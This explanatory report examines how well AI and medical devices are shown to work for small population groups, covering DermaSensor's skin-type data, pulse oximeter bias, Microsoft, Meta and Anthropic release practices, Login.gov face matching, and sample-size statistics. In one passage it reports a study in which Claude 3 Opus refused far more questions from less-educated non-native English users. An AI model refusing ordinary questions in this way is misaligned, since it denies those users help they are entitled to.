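| Fitzpatrick skin type | Patients in main trial | Melanomas the device detected | Doctors' melanoma sensitivity, without and then with the device |
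|---|---|---|---|
| I | 99 | 10 of 10 | 74.0%, 81.2% (4 lesions) |
| II | 278 | 11 of 12 | 80.7%, 86.1% (9 lesions) |
| III | 352 | 11 of 14 | 59.6%, 75.1% (7 lesions) |
| IV | 148 | 4 of 5 | 72.7%, 57.8% (2 lesions) |
| V | 110 | 5 of 6 | 45.5%, 48.1% (3 lesions) |
| VI | 18 | 1 of 1 | No lesions |

Patients with skin types IV to VI had 12 melanomas. The device detected 10 and the doctors detected 8, which the FDA described as "suggestive of a margin of safety". Twelve cases are a weak basis for any conclusion, because detecting 10 of them is compatible with a true sensitivity from about 52% to 98%, and chance could easily produce a difference of two cases.

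The FDA also wrote that the device improved doctors' performance in patients aged 40 and over with skin types I to VI. The agency's own figures do not support this for type IV, where doctors detected fewer melanomas after seeing the device's result, or for type VI, where there were no melanomas to detect. Two lesions are far too few to show whether the device harms or helps patients with type IV skin.

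Counting all skin cancers gives more evidence. According to CancerNetwork's *FDA Clears Non Invasive AI Device for Skin Cancer Detection*, researchers found 48 cancers in people with skin types IV to VI, and the device had a sensitivity of 92%, compared with 96% in types I to III. These results are fairly reassuring about the common, slower-spreading cancers but less informative about melanoma, the most likely of the three to spread and kill.

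Even these numbers may overstate how much anyone knows about people with brown or black skin. Venkatesh, Kadakia and Gilbert (2024) point out in *Learnings from the First AI-enabled Skin Cancer Device* that 97.1% of the trial's patients were White and that 13% had skin of type V or VI. Only 29 of the 1,005 patients were not White, and only 7 were Black. Yet the investigators classified 128 patients as type V or VI, so at least 99 of those 128 must have been White.

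Some of them may have been among the trial's 79 Hispanic patients, who can be of any race. But the trial defined the Fitzpatrick types by how easily skin burns and tans, so a White person who tans easily could count as type V. The training data also included few people with dark skin. Of 1,067 patients, 8 had type V skin and 3 had type VI, and the company had no record of skin type for about a third. A second set of 438 patients, which the company used to tune the algorithm, included 70 people with type V or VI skin.

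The FDA treated limited evidence about age differently from limited evidence about skin type. The trial enrolled adults aged 22 and over, but the FDA authorized the device only for people aged 40 and over. The device had detected 5 of the 7 melanomas in patients under 40, and excluding them raised its melanoma sensitivity from 87.5% to 90.2%. The authorized use did include people with darker skin types, a group with 12 melanomas. Observed sensitivity was somewhat higher in that group than in patients under 40 (83% against 71%), but there were too few cases to tell whether the true figures differ.

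For patients with skin types IV to VI, the FDA relied on the label. It states that less data is available on the device's sensitivity for melanoma in these patients, and that doctors should base referral of suspicious pigmented lesions "primarily" on clinical concern. A doctor who follows this advice will give the device little weight in the cases where a miss would be most dangerous. The advice is sensible, but it works only if doctors know the label and follow it in a busy clinic. It also means that these patients get less of whatever benefit the device offers.

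The label also excludes the palms, the soles and the areas under the nails, where the company did not test the device. Melanomas in people with dark skin often appear in those places. A device could therefore perform equally well on every skin type in a trial and still be less useful to people with dark skin.

### The follow-up study

As a condition of authorization, the FDA required the company to do more testing after release, including in groups that had few melanomas in the earlier studies, The Hospitalist reported. According to BiotechHunter's *DermaSensor Postmarket Surveillance Study*, the study began on October 8, 2024, and the company expects to finish collecting its main data in April 2027, which is more than three years after authorization.

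In May 2026, FindATrial's *Evaluating the DermaSensor device for detecting melanoma* listed 396 planned participants, two recruiting sites, in Florida and North Carolina, and no results. DermaSensor's *Clinical Compendium 2025*, a November 2025 summary of the company's evidence, repeated the label's caution about skin types IV to VI and did not describe the follow-up study.

Even if the new study finishes on time, it may find too few melanomas in skin types IV to VI to settle the question. The main trial found 48 melanomas in 1,005 patients, 12 of them in types IV to VI. At the same rate, the new study's 396 patients would have about 19 melanomas, about 5 of them in types IV to VI. The number in types IV to VI should be higher than that, because the new study takes only patients whose lesions look like melanoma, but even three times as many would be only about 14.

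The company could improve on this by deliberately recruiting people with darker skin. The entry criteria in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *DermaSensor Postmarket Surveillance Study* admit people aged 40 and over from any ethnic group and set no minimum number for any skin type. The protocol may contain a target that the registry entry omits. If it doesn't, the company could complete the required study and leave the original gap almost as wide.

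Other required device studies often run late. Under section 522 of the main US drug and device law, the FDA can separately order companies to monitor certain devices after release. In June 2026, the FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Database* listed 21 active orders and classed the studies under 12 as delayed. Completed studies drop off the list, so that share overstates how often companies fall behind. DermaSensor is not listed, probably because its obligation comes from its De Novo authorization.

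### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

Pulse oximeters show what can happen when a device known to work less well for some groups becomes standard equipment. An oximeter clips onto a finger, shines red and infrared light through it, and estimates blood oxygen from how much of each kind of light the blood absorbs. Skin pigment also absorbs light, which can make the estimate less accurate. Most oximeters don't use AI, but they pose the same regulatory problem.

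Laboratory researchers reported in 2005 that skin pigment affected the accuracy of pulse oximeters at low oxygen levels. The issue got much more attention after Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues (2020) published *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, which compared hospital patients' oximeter readings with blood tests taken at almost the same time. When the oximeter read 92% to 96%, a range that usually reassures doctors, the true oxygen level was below 88% for 11.7% of readings from Black patients and 3.6% of readings from White patients. A doctor who trusts such a reading may withhold oxygen from a seriously ill patient or send them home.

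The researchers classified patients by race and did not measure skin tone, and other differences between patients may have contributed to the disparity. An FDA advisory panel convened in November 2022 thought that poor blood flow and other factors explained part of it, but still concluded that the evidence showed worse performance in patients with dark skin and a greater risk to them.

The FDA's 2013 guidance recommended that companies test a pulse oximeter on at least two darkly pigmented people, or 15% of the participants if that was more. The FDA judged accuracy by a single overall figure, the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the oximeter's reading and the blood test. For most finger oximeters, the limit was 3 percentage points.

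An invented example shows how little protection this gave. Suppose an oximeter is right on average for 85% of the readings, with a typical scatter of 2 points. For the other 15%, all from people with dark skin, it has the same scatter but reads 4 points too high on average. The overall error is

√(0.85 × 2² + 0.15 × (4² + 2²)) = √6.4 ≈ 2.5

or 2.5 points, comfortably within the limit. Yet a person with dark skin and a true level of 88% would, on average, get a reading of 92%.

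In January 2025, the FDA published a draft replacement, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). It recommends testing at least 150 people, with at least 25% in each of three bands of skin tone, so a 150-person study would include at least 38 people with the darkest skin. Companies would grade skin tone on the Monk scale, a chart of ten shades, instead of using race. The FDA also wants companies to show that accuracy does not differ too much across skin tones, so an oximeter like the one in the example could no longer pass on its overall error alone.

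Two decades passed between the 2005 laboratory study and this draft. The agency issued a safety warning in 2021, and from 2022 it worked with the University of California San Francisco and Stanford University on studies of hospitalized adults and children. It would have been easier to demand that research from manufacturers before hospitals depended on their products. Even if finalized, the guidance would be only a recommendation, because FDA guidance binds companies only where it restates a legal requirement. Companies are legally required to follow the special controls in the 2026 skin-cancer order.

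### AI devices in general

Also in January 2025, the FDA published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a broader draft covering AI devices of all kinds. It recommends that companies test on data representing the patients who will use the device and report performance for relevant subgroups, such as those defined by age, sex, race and ethnicity. It also recommends that they use the labeling to describe known gaps and plan how to monitor performance after release. The draft sets no general threshold for subgroup performance, which would be difficult across products as different as heart monitors and cancer detectors.

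These recommendations apply only to software that the FDA reviews. US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device, mainly programs that give health professionals recommendations and let them check the reasons. In January 2026, the FDA revised its *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance to leave more of this software outside its review. The 2022 version generally treated a program as a device if it gave a single recommendation rather than a list of options. Under the new version, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions.

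A hospital could therefore use a program that reads patients' records and recommends a treatment even if the FDA never asked how well it works for any group. The FDA still regulates skin-cancer software such as DermaSensor, because the legal exclusion doesn't cover programs that analyze medical images or signals.

### What companies publish

Outsiders can't see how most FDA-reviewed AI devices perform for different groups. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the public summaries of 692 devices the FDA authorized from 1995 to 2023. Only 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of study participants, and 81.6% did not report their ages.

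Stating who took part is also much less demanding than giving results for each group. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found clinical studies in the summaries of 505 of 903 devices. Of those 505, 28.7% had data by sex and 23.2% addressed age groups.

The FDA may have seen more than this. Companies submit much longer files than the public summaries, and an agency reviewer can ask for a subgroup analysis that is never published. But a hospital choosing a device, or a doctor deciding whether to trust it for a particular patient, has only the published information. DermaSensor's summary shows that detailed reporting is feasible, and that detail let readers see how few melanomas in darker skin supported the authorization.

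### Europe and the UK

The FDA authorizes devices itself, whereas in the EU private organizations called notified bodies certify all but the lowest-risk ones. DermaSensor obtained its European mark in 2020, the year the American trial began, so Europeans could buy the device before that trial had produced any results by skin type. As of March 2026, the FDA had not authorized any phone or web app that lets people assess their own skin lesions, but Google had already released DermAssist in Europe.

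EU law generally requires manufacturers to plan clinical follow-up after a device's release or justify not doing so, whereas the FDA's 2026 order creates a similar default for only one type of device. But the EU requires manufacturers to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and the highest-risk class, so for other devices outsiders may find it harder to check the evidence for a particular group.

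After a device is legally on sale in the UK, the NHS can still decide whether and how to use it, as NICE's conditions on DERM show. The NHS can make DERM's extra human review part of the clinic's routine, whereas each doctor using DermaSensor has to remember the label's caution about darker skin.

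## What do AI developers do now before releasing a system to different populations?

Outside medicine, AI developers usually decide for themselves when to release a system. Several large developers test for differences between groups, and Microsoft tells its teams to set numerical targets for those differences. However, none of the developers' policies described below requires a company to withhold a system from a group because the group's results are poor or missing. Meta comes closest. It uses a performance threshold to decide which languages its Llama models officially support, but people can still use the models in other languages. Login.gov, a US government service, promised to hold back face matching until a review showed that it was fair, but released it before the final results of its own study were due.

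### Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* (2022) requires the company's product teams to name the demographic groups that may get worse service from their systems, including groups defined by a combination of traits. Teams must check how well their data represent these groups and collect more data to fill the gaps. For each measure of performance, they then set "Responsible Release Criteria", which consist of a maximum difference between groups and any minimum level that all groups should reach.

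The fairness rules don't work as a gate, because they don't tell a team that misses its targets to delay the release or exclude the affected group. Suppose a team building a speech recognizer sets a target of at least 90% of words right for every group, with a gap of no more than 3 points between groups. In testing, the system gets 95% right for most speakers and 87% for speakers of one dialect, so it misses both targets. The team must then reconsider the design and the training data. If a gap remains, the team must record any "justifiable factors" that explain it, such as background noise, and tell customers which groups may get worse results.

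Microsoft handles other shortfalls in much the same way:

| What falls short | What the team must do |
|---|---|
| Performance for a group | Reconsider the design, record what explains any remaining gap, and tell customers |
| People's ability to oversee the system | Agree a plan with reviewers for managing the gap until the team can close it |
| Reliability in the expected conditions | Try to fix the fault, and otherwise reconsider the intended uses and update the documentation |
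| Evidence that the system suits an intended use | Stop advertising the use and warn customers, act to close the gap, or discontinue the system |

The rule on intended uses is the strictest of these. It could protect a group if the team defined the use by population, for example as transcribing the speech of people who stammer. Reviewers must also recheck a system's impact assessment before each new stage of release. They could presumably object to a large gap at that point, but the Standard doesn't say they should.

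Microsoft's fairness rule on quality of service applies only to differences that the company "can remedy by building the system differently". A team that sees no way to fix a gap could therefore argue that the rule doesn't apply, even though withholding the system might then be the only way to protect the group. In Microsoft's impact assessment template, teams enter "N/A" for any fairness goal that doesn't apply. The Standard also lets each team set its own targets and doesn't say how many members of a group a test needs. The FDA, by contrast, can refuse a device, but its 2026 order on skin-cancer software set no minimum for each group.

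Microsoft has said little in public about how teams use these targets. Its best-known example is speech recognition. In 2020, Stanford researchers tested systems from five companies, including Microsoft, and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* (Microsoft, 2022) describes how the company worked on its speech-to-text system. It brought in experts to find out why performance varied and had to work out how to collect recordings from communities respectfully. The Standard records the process the team followed. The Standard grew partly out of repairing a product that was already on sale, which may be why it covers repair in much more detail than refusing a release.

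### Lists of supported languages

Companies that let people download their models often publish a list of the languages the models support. Like a drug's label, the list warns people about gaps in the evidence but doesn't stop them from using the model.

Meta's Llama 3.3 supports English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai, according to *llama3.3 70b*, which reproduces Meta's description of the model. Meta warns that the model may also produce text in languages other than "those that meet performance thresholds for safety and helpfulness". It strongly discourages developers from using the model for conversation in these other languages unless they first fine-tune it (train it further) and add controls.

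Meta does apply a threshold to each language, but a language that misses it loses only official support. Meta doesn't give the thresholds there either. A Swahili speaker can't tell whether Llama did badly in Swahili or Meta never tested it in that language. Doctors face the same ambiguity when a drug label says "not established".

Meta sets stricter written limits for Llama 4. Its description of the model, reproduced on NVIDIA's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* page, lists 12 languages and classes use in any other language as "out-of-scope", although Meta trained the model on text in 200. Yet in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta allows developers to fine-tune Llama for other languages if they follow its license and acceptable use policy, and doesn't ask them to show that the resulting model works.

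Meta's terms bar companies and individuals based in the EU from using the Llama models that handle both images and text, although Europeans may use products that other companies build with them. Meta's stated reason in 2024 was uncertainty about EU regulation, not how well the models work for Europeans.

Once somebody downloads Llama, Meta can't see what they type or what the model answers. It therefore has no direct way to find out how often people use an unsupported language or how badly the model performs in it, whereas a drug company at least receives reports of side effects.

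A claim of language support can also pass from one model to the next, much as gaps in evidence pass between medical devices. NVIDIA built *Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1.5* on Llama 3.3 and retrained it with a focus on English conversation. The new model's page lists the same seven other languages as supported as Llama 3.3's does. A developer who wanted to use it in Thai would need new test results, because training that improves a model's English can make it worse in other languages.

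### Age limits

Anthropic offers Claude.ai, its consumer app, only to people aged 18 and over. This is a form of selective deployment, but Anthropic doesn't base it on evidence that Claude works badly for teenagers, and it names no test result that would lift the limit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes tests of child safety risks, such as whether the model helps people who want to exploit children. Those tests don't measure whether a 15-year-old gets accurate answers they can understand.

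The limit also applies only to the app, not the underlying model. Other companies can build Claude into products for children if they follow additional safeguards. A child might therefore use Claude through a homework program even if no one has published results for that age group.

### What system cards report

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card, a short document that reports a model's performance separately for groups defined by traits such as age, sex and skin type. The system cards that companies now publish with large models can exceed 300 pages, but they mainly cover overall ability and dangerous uses or behavior.

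Anthropic's September 2026 card covers two versions of one model, which differ only in their safeguards. It includes several tests that involve groups, but the published results are averages:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Knowledge questions in 42 languages | 94.0% correct on average |
| Knowledge questions in 10 Indian languages and English | 93.0% correct on average |
| Harmful requests in seven languages, on Claude.ai | 99.5% harmless responses, all languages combined |
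| Questions that invite stereotypes about age, race, gender, disability and other traits | 89.9% correct when the question supplies the answer and 100% when it doesn't, all traits combined |
| 5,000 conversations about health | Score of 66.7%, all patients combined |

An average over 42 languages can hide a serious failure in one of them. If the model got only 60% of questions right in one language, the other 41 would need to average 94.8% to produce the published figure. The stereotype test measures whether the model makes prejudiced guesses about older or disabled people, for example, but not whether those people get good answers when they use the model.

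Anthropic acknowledges in the card that output quality varies by language. In February 2026, the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was Anthropic's first to assess the gap between English and several low-resource languages (those with little text for a model to learn from). The card for its June model gives average scores on three multilingual tests. The lowest, 90.5%, was on questions from regional exams in 44 languages, a test that the September card omits.

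None of these scores was a condition of release. In the Sonnet 4.6 card, Anthropic explains its release decision by citing its Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals with catastrophic risks. The card for Claude Opus 4.8, released later in 2026, describes a similar process, with thresholds for abilities such as helping people make biological weapons. It lists language scores among the model's capabilities, with no required minimum.

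According to multiplex's *Checking in on multilingual large language models*, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 also includes scores on a translated knowledge test, and Google has reported Gemini 3's results on a common-sense test covering more than 100 languages. Both companies have policies under which test results can delay a release, but like Anthropic's, these policies concern severe dangers such as cyberattacks and don't specify how well a system must work for each group.

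### How large are the gaps now?

The gap between languages on exam questions has shrunk very quickly. *30-point English-Swahili performance gap with clear language family hierarchy* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study in which the best model tested, Qwen2.5-72B, got 70.3% of questions right in English and 40.1% in Swahili.

Anthropic's developer guidance gives more recent figures for its own models. They come from a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects, which professional translators put into 14 languages. The table gives each model's score as a percentage of its own score in English. It compares the five models on the October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page with the four on the June 2026 version.

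| Language | Best model, October 2025 | Weakest model, October 2025 | Best model, June 2026 | Weakest model, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 96.7% | 80.1% | 99.4% | 96.6% |
| Bengali | 95.2% | 72.9% | 99.2% | 95.4% |
| Swahili | 89.5% | 64.7% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 78.9% | 46.1% | 98.5% | 87.0% |

The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. For the June scores, Anthropic ran the models at their highest effort setting and left out questions that its safety filters blocked or that went unanswered, up to 1.7% of the total. But the improvement is too large for these differences to explain. If Anthropic had withheld its best model from Yoruba speakers in October 2025 because of these scores, that reason would have largely disappeared within about eight months.

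The gap between languages still depends on the model. In June, the weakest of the four models got 13% fewer questions right in Yoruba than in English, while the best got 1.5% fewer. A gate that applied only to a developer's best model would miss the larger gap, even though many people use cheaper models.

Good exam results also don't show that a model understands a patient who describes chest pain in everyday Yoruba. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* that most tests use languages spoken mainly in rich Western countries. They find that current models still understand some languages better than others.

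Researchers have also found gaps in medical advice. Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the description of who the patient was. The models recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as clinically appropriate. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as high-income.

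This method is useful for groups that are scarce in medical data, because researchers can change a patient's description without finding new patients. But it measures only how a model's output changes when the description places the patient in a different group. It would not reveal, for instance, that a disease looks different in that group or that its members describe their symptoms in unusual ways.

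A model can also treat people differently because of their education or fluency in English. AI Productivity describes a study in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 on users who differed in education, English proficiency and country of origin. The researchers invented the users and described them to the model before each question. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer nearly 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.6% when it had no description of the user. An average score for answers in English would not have revealed this problem. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the figures are out of date.

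### Login.gov and face matching

Login.gov lets people use one account to sign in to the websites of more than 50 US agencies. Some agencies need to verify who is signing in, and software can do this by comparing a selfie with the photo on an ID card. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs Login.gov, worried that this software would wrongly reject people from some racial groups more often. In 2022 it ruled out such tools "until rigorous review has given us confidence that they can be implemented equitably", according to Biometric Update's *GSA finds bias in facial recognition errors, plans tests but no deployment*.

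That promise was a gate, although it did not include a threshold. Biometric Update's *US seeks input for biometrics equity study* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a standard for proving identity that requires biometrics, such as face matching, for anyone who isn't checked in person. Keeping the promise meant that Login.gov didn't meet this standard, and a watchdog found in 2023 that GSA officials had misled other agencies about this. Government Executive's *GSA is looking for participants for its facial recognition study* (2023) reported that in August of that year, Login.gov was still checking identities by matching personal data instead.

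The General Services Administration (GSA) set up a study to help it decide whether to adopt face matching. FedScoop reported that 4,000 participants tested products from five vendors. According to GSA, having 4,000 participants allowed equal representation of five racial and ethnic groups, or about 800 people in each. A random sample of 4,000 Americans would include only about 50 American Indians, so GSA spent nine months recruiting through colleges and other organizations.

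The early results came out in September 2024. Government Executive (2024) reported that one of the five products performed worse with Black people, and that even the best wrongly rejected about 10% of genuine users overall. Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective* concluded that face matching could work well across groups, but that performance depended heavily on the vendor.

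The researchers estimated the best product's false rejection rate at 10.5%, with a margin of error of 4.5 points. They called the product equitable because the rate for every group fell within that margin. But a margin that wide could hide a real difference of several points between groups.

GSA launched face matching before the final report was out. It began a pilot in May 2024 and by October was offering face matching to all its partner agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Login.gov officially launches facial recognition tech*. The full peer-reviewed results were due in 2025. *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) reports that when Nextgov/FCW asked about this, GSA replied that its vendor's algorithm was among the best in NIST's tests. That is relevant evidence, but a test of the algorithm alone can miss other reasons for a rejection, such as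 a poor phone camera or a worn ID card.

GSA was also under pressure to move faster. Biometric Update's *Login.gov certified for IAL2 by Kantara with selfie biometrics addition* reports that Login.gov obtained certification under the NIST standard just before GAO urged GSA to finish its pilot. In *Identity Verification* (2024), GAO called on GSA to address NIST's guidance and learn from the pilot.

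The early results gave GSA some reason to believe that a well-chosen product would be fair, and people can still prove their identity in person if the software rejects them. But GSA had set its own condition and could decide for itself when it had met it. Because the condition had no threshold, nobody could point to a result that fell short and hold GSA to its promise.

### What medical products have that general-purpose models lack

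A medical product such as DermaSensor has a stated use, but people use chatbots for almost anything, and the developer may disclaim the riskiest uses. Anthropic states that Claude is not intended to diagnose or treat any medical condition, but it tests Claude on thousands of conversations about health. A gate for a general-purpose model would have to specify tasks as well as groups, because a model might do well on exam questions in Yoruba but give poor medical advice in that language.

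Drug companies also know roughly who will take their products, since they can look up how many people have the disease and how old they are. A chatbot developer often doesn't know whether a user is disabled or over 80, and asking would intrude on the user's privacy. Language is an exception because the developer can see it in what the user types. That may be one reason developers publish more results by language than by age or disability.

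Meta addresses its warnings about languages to developers, who may not pass them on, and writes them in English, which the people they concern may not read. Most people who use a chatbot have no equivalent of a prescribing doctor, who can read a drug's label and decide whether a warning applies to the patient.

AI companies constantly change their products, whereas a drug's formula stays the same after the trial. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article about Claude Fable 5, notes that Anthropic can adjust the model's safety filters at any time, so test scores describe "a moving target". The filters can also pass a request to an older model, which answers instead. Test results for a group may therefore not apply to the version or model that a member of that group gets.

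The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, as it did with sintilimab, but developers can release a chatbot without a regulator approving its results for each group. Some laws do apply to how companies treat different groups.

These differences are smaller when a company builds a product for one purpose. A hospital that uses a language model to sort patient messages knows what the system is for and which languages its patients speak. It can also ask the supplier not to change the model without notice. A gate is much easier to write for that product than for the underlying model.

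### What AI makes easier

AI developers can retest their products far more easily than drug companies can. Gilead needed years and a large trial to get results for women on Descovy. Once translators have prepared an exam in Yoruba, a developer can give it to every new model before release, without putting any Yoruba speakers at risk.

Developers can also correct some faults quickly. Before launching Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that the model sometimes implied that self-harm was a valid way of coping. It partly fixed this by adding instructions to the system prompt, the text that the Claude.ai app gives the model before each conversation. In longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately 60% of the time without the app's system prompt and 94% of the time with it, though some of this improvement may have come from older instructions on the subject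 in the same prompt. A developer could use the same method to correct a fault that affects one group, such as giving adult medicine doses for children.

After release, companies that run their own models can measure how those models behave for different users. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan) describes how Anthropic analyzed 309,815 anonymized conversations in the 20 languages people use most on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 for each combination of model and language. Anthropic was studying the values Claude expressed rather than its accuracy, but a company could sample conversations similarly to look for errors. The study could not show how Claude treats speakers of languages less used on Claude.ai, because it didn't include them.

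Retesting costs little only when a good test already exists. Somebody has to pay to create the first exam in Yoruba, and testing a skin-cancer system requires photographs of real melanomas on dark skin. Rapid updates can also do harm, because a change that improves average performance may make a model worse in one language. To catch that, a developer would have to repeat the tests for each group before every significant update. If a model is available to download, the developer can release a better version but can't make anyone stop using the old one.

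## How much evidence about a group is enough?

To show that a test detects more than 90% of cancers in a group, a developer needs at least 29 people with cancer from that group, and usually many more. If the test's true sensitivity is 95%, the developer needs 179 such patients for a good chance of showing that it exceeds 90%. For many underrepresented groups, developers can't collect that many cases in a reasonable time. They can draw on results from other groups, or on substitutes such as synthetic images, but they then assume some of the similarity that the evaluation was supposed to check.

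### Twenty cancers and a thousand

Suppose a skin cancer tool detects 19 of 20 cancers in a small group and 950 of 1,000 in a large one. Its observed sensitivity is 95% in both groups. The 95% confidence interval runs from 93.5% to 96.3% for the large group but from about 75% to 99.9% for the small one, so the tool might miss a quarter of the cancers in the small group or almost none.

These are "exact" intervals, which come directly from the probability of each possible number of misses. Many people use a simpler formula,

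p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the observed sensitivity and n is the number of cancers. For 19 out of 20, this gives 85.4% to 104.6%. The upper end is impossible, and the lower end is ten points too optimistic. *%diag_test*, a paper on software for evaluating diagnostic tests, warns that the formula is unreliable for small samples and for proportions close to 0 or 1. Results for an underrepresented group often have both problems.

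Both methods also assume that cases are independent, but twenty photographs of the same five melanomas provide much less evidence than photographs of twenty different melanomas. For example, *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) reused 4,282 audio clips from the Stanford study of speech recognition, but the clips came from only 105 speakers.

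### The zero-miss test

The smallest sample that can pass a test for sensitivity above 90% is one with no misses. (The FDA requires 90% overall for one type of skin-cancer device.) If a tool's true sensitivity were exactly 90%, its chance of detecting all n cancers in a sample would be 0.9ⁿ. To keep the risk of passing such a tool below 5%, the developer needs enough cancers to bring 0.9ⁿ below 0.05:

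0.9²⁸ = 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ = 0.047

So 29 cancers with no misses are enough. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the upper 95% limit on the miss rate after n cases without a miss as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which the rule of three approximates as 3/n. This limit is one-sided because the gate is only meant to rule out sensitivity that is too low. A regulator who used the lower end of the usual two-sided interval would need 36 cancers with no misses.

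The zero-miss test needs few cases, but it often rejects tools that meet the standard. A tool that truly detects 95% of cancers has only a 23% chance of detecting all 29 (0.95²⁹ = 0.23), so the group would be denied this adequate tool 77% of the time.

Allowing some misses gives good tools a better chance of passing, but it requires testing more cases. In every row of this table, a tool with a true sensitivity of 90% or less has under a 5% chance of passing.

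| Cancers in the sample | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if true sensitivity is 95% | Chance of passing if true sensitivity is 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 32% | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% | 88% |
| 103 | 5 | 59% | 98% |
| 179 | 11 | 81% | Over 99.9% |

Researchers usually plan a study to have at least an 80% chance of success. That takes 179 cancers for a tool with 95% sensitivity, but only 61 for one with 98%. The number of cases needed therefore depends heavily on how far the tool's true sensitivity is above the threshold.

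By this standard, some existing evidence is very thin. Even if DermaSensor had detected all 12 melanomas that its main trial found in people with skin types IV to VI, the result would only have shown that its sensitivity was above 78%.

### Why the cases are hard to find

Only people who have the disease count toward sensitivity. DermaSensor's trial had 276 patients with skin types IV to VI, but only 12 melanomas were found among them. At the same rate, finding 179 melanomas would take about 4,100 patients with these skin types, four times the size of the whole trial. Those patients had already gone to a doctor with a suspicious lesion. If a tool screens the general public for a disease that one person in 1,000 has, finding 179 cases means testing about 179,000 members of the group.

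Specificity is much easier to estimate than sensitivity, because most people in the group don't have cancer. A developer may therefore know quite precisely how often a tool raises false alarms in a group, but have little idea how often it misses cancer.

A sample that is big enough overall can still include very few members of a group. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives an example in which standard software recommends at least 511 patients to build a model of kidney injury. A random sample of that size would include about 370 White patients, 40 Black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian, and only some of them would develop the injury.

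Developers can find cases faster by searching hospital archives or recruiting at specialist clinics. But if the archived melanomas are larger or more advanced than those the tool will be used on, they may be easier to detect, and collecting more of them won't correct the error in the performance estimate. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, show this with conversations in which users had rated language models' answers. They drew samples in which rejected answers were about twice as likely to appear as other answers. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

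### "No significant difference" does not mean equal

Developers often compare a group's results with everybody else's and report no significant difference. With a small group, this finding is likely even if the tool works much worse for that group. Suppose the tool detects 17 of 20 cancers in the small group and 950 of 1,000 in the large one. It misses 15% of cancers in the small group and 5% in the large one, yet a standard test (Fisher's exact test) gives a p-value of 0.08, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. If those were the true miss rates, a study of this size would fail to find a significant difference about 65% of the time.

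In very small groups, only an extreme disparity can be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) considers a model that gives a negative result to half the population. In a group of ten people, at least nine would need to receive a negative result for the method to detect a disadvantage. Below a certain group size, even a negative result for every member would not be enough.

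*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) points out that an audit can find no disparity for at least three reasons: there is none, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small for a disparity to be detected. The printed result looks the same in each case.

A better approach is to check whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. The developer sets the largest acceptable shortfall in advance, say 5 points, and the tool passes for a group only if the confidence interval for the difference excludes anything worse. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, a paper about testing cattle for tuberculosis, similarly describes assessing a test by checking whether the interval contains values that users would find unacceptable. For the tool that detected 19 of 20 cancers in one group and 950 of 1,000 in the other, the observed difference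 is zero, but the data can't rule out a shortfall of nearly 20 points.

### Borrowing from other groups

If a group has only 20 cases, results from other groups may still say something about it. A hierarchical model treats the groups' true sensitivities as scattered around a common average, and estimates each one as a weighted average:

estimate = w × (the group's own result) + (1 − w) × (the average across groups)

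w = σ² / (σ² + d)

Here d is the variance due to chance in the group's own result, and σ² is the variance in true sensitivity between groups. For a small group, d is large and w is small, so the estimate moves, or "shrinks", toward the average.

Suppose the tool detects 16 of 20 cancers in a group, or 80%, and the average across groups is 94%. With 20 cases, d is 0.8 × 0.2 / 20 = 0.008. If the groups' true sensitivities have a standard deviation of 4 points, σ² is 0.04² = 0.0016. Then

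w = 0.0016 / (0.0016 + 0.008) = 1/6

estimate = (1/6 × 80%) + (5/6 × 94%) = 91.7%

The tool missed 4 of the group's 20 cancers, but its estimated sensitivity is now above 90%. If the standard deviation between groups were 10 points instead of 4, the estimate from the same 20 cases would be 86.2%. Whether the estimate reaches the threshold therefore depends on how much groups differ, which is hard to learn from a few groups. The assumed standard deviation matters less with more cases. If the tool had detected 160 of 200 cancers, the estimate would be 84.7% even with a standard deviation of 4 points.

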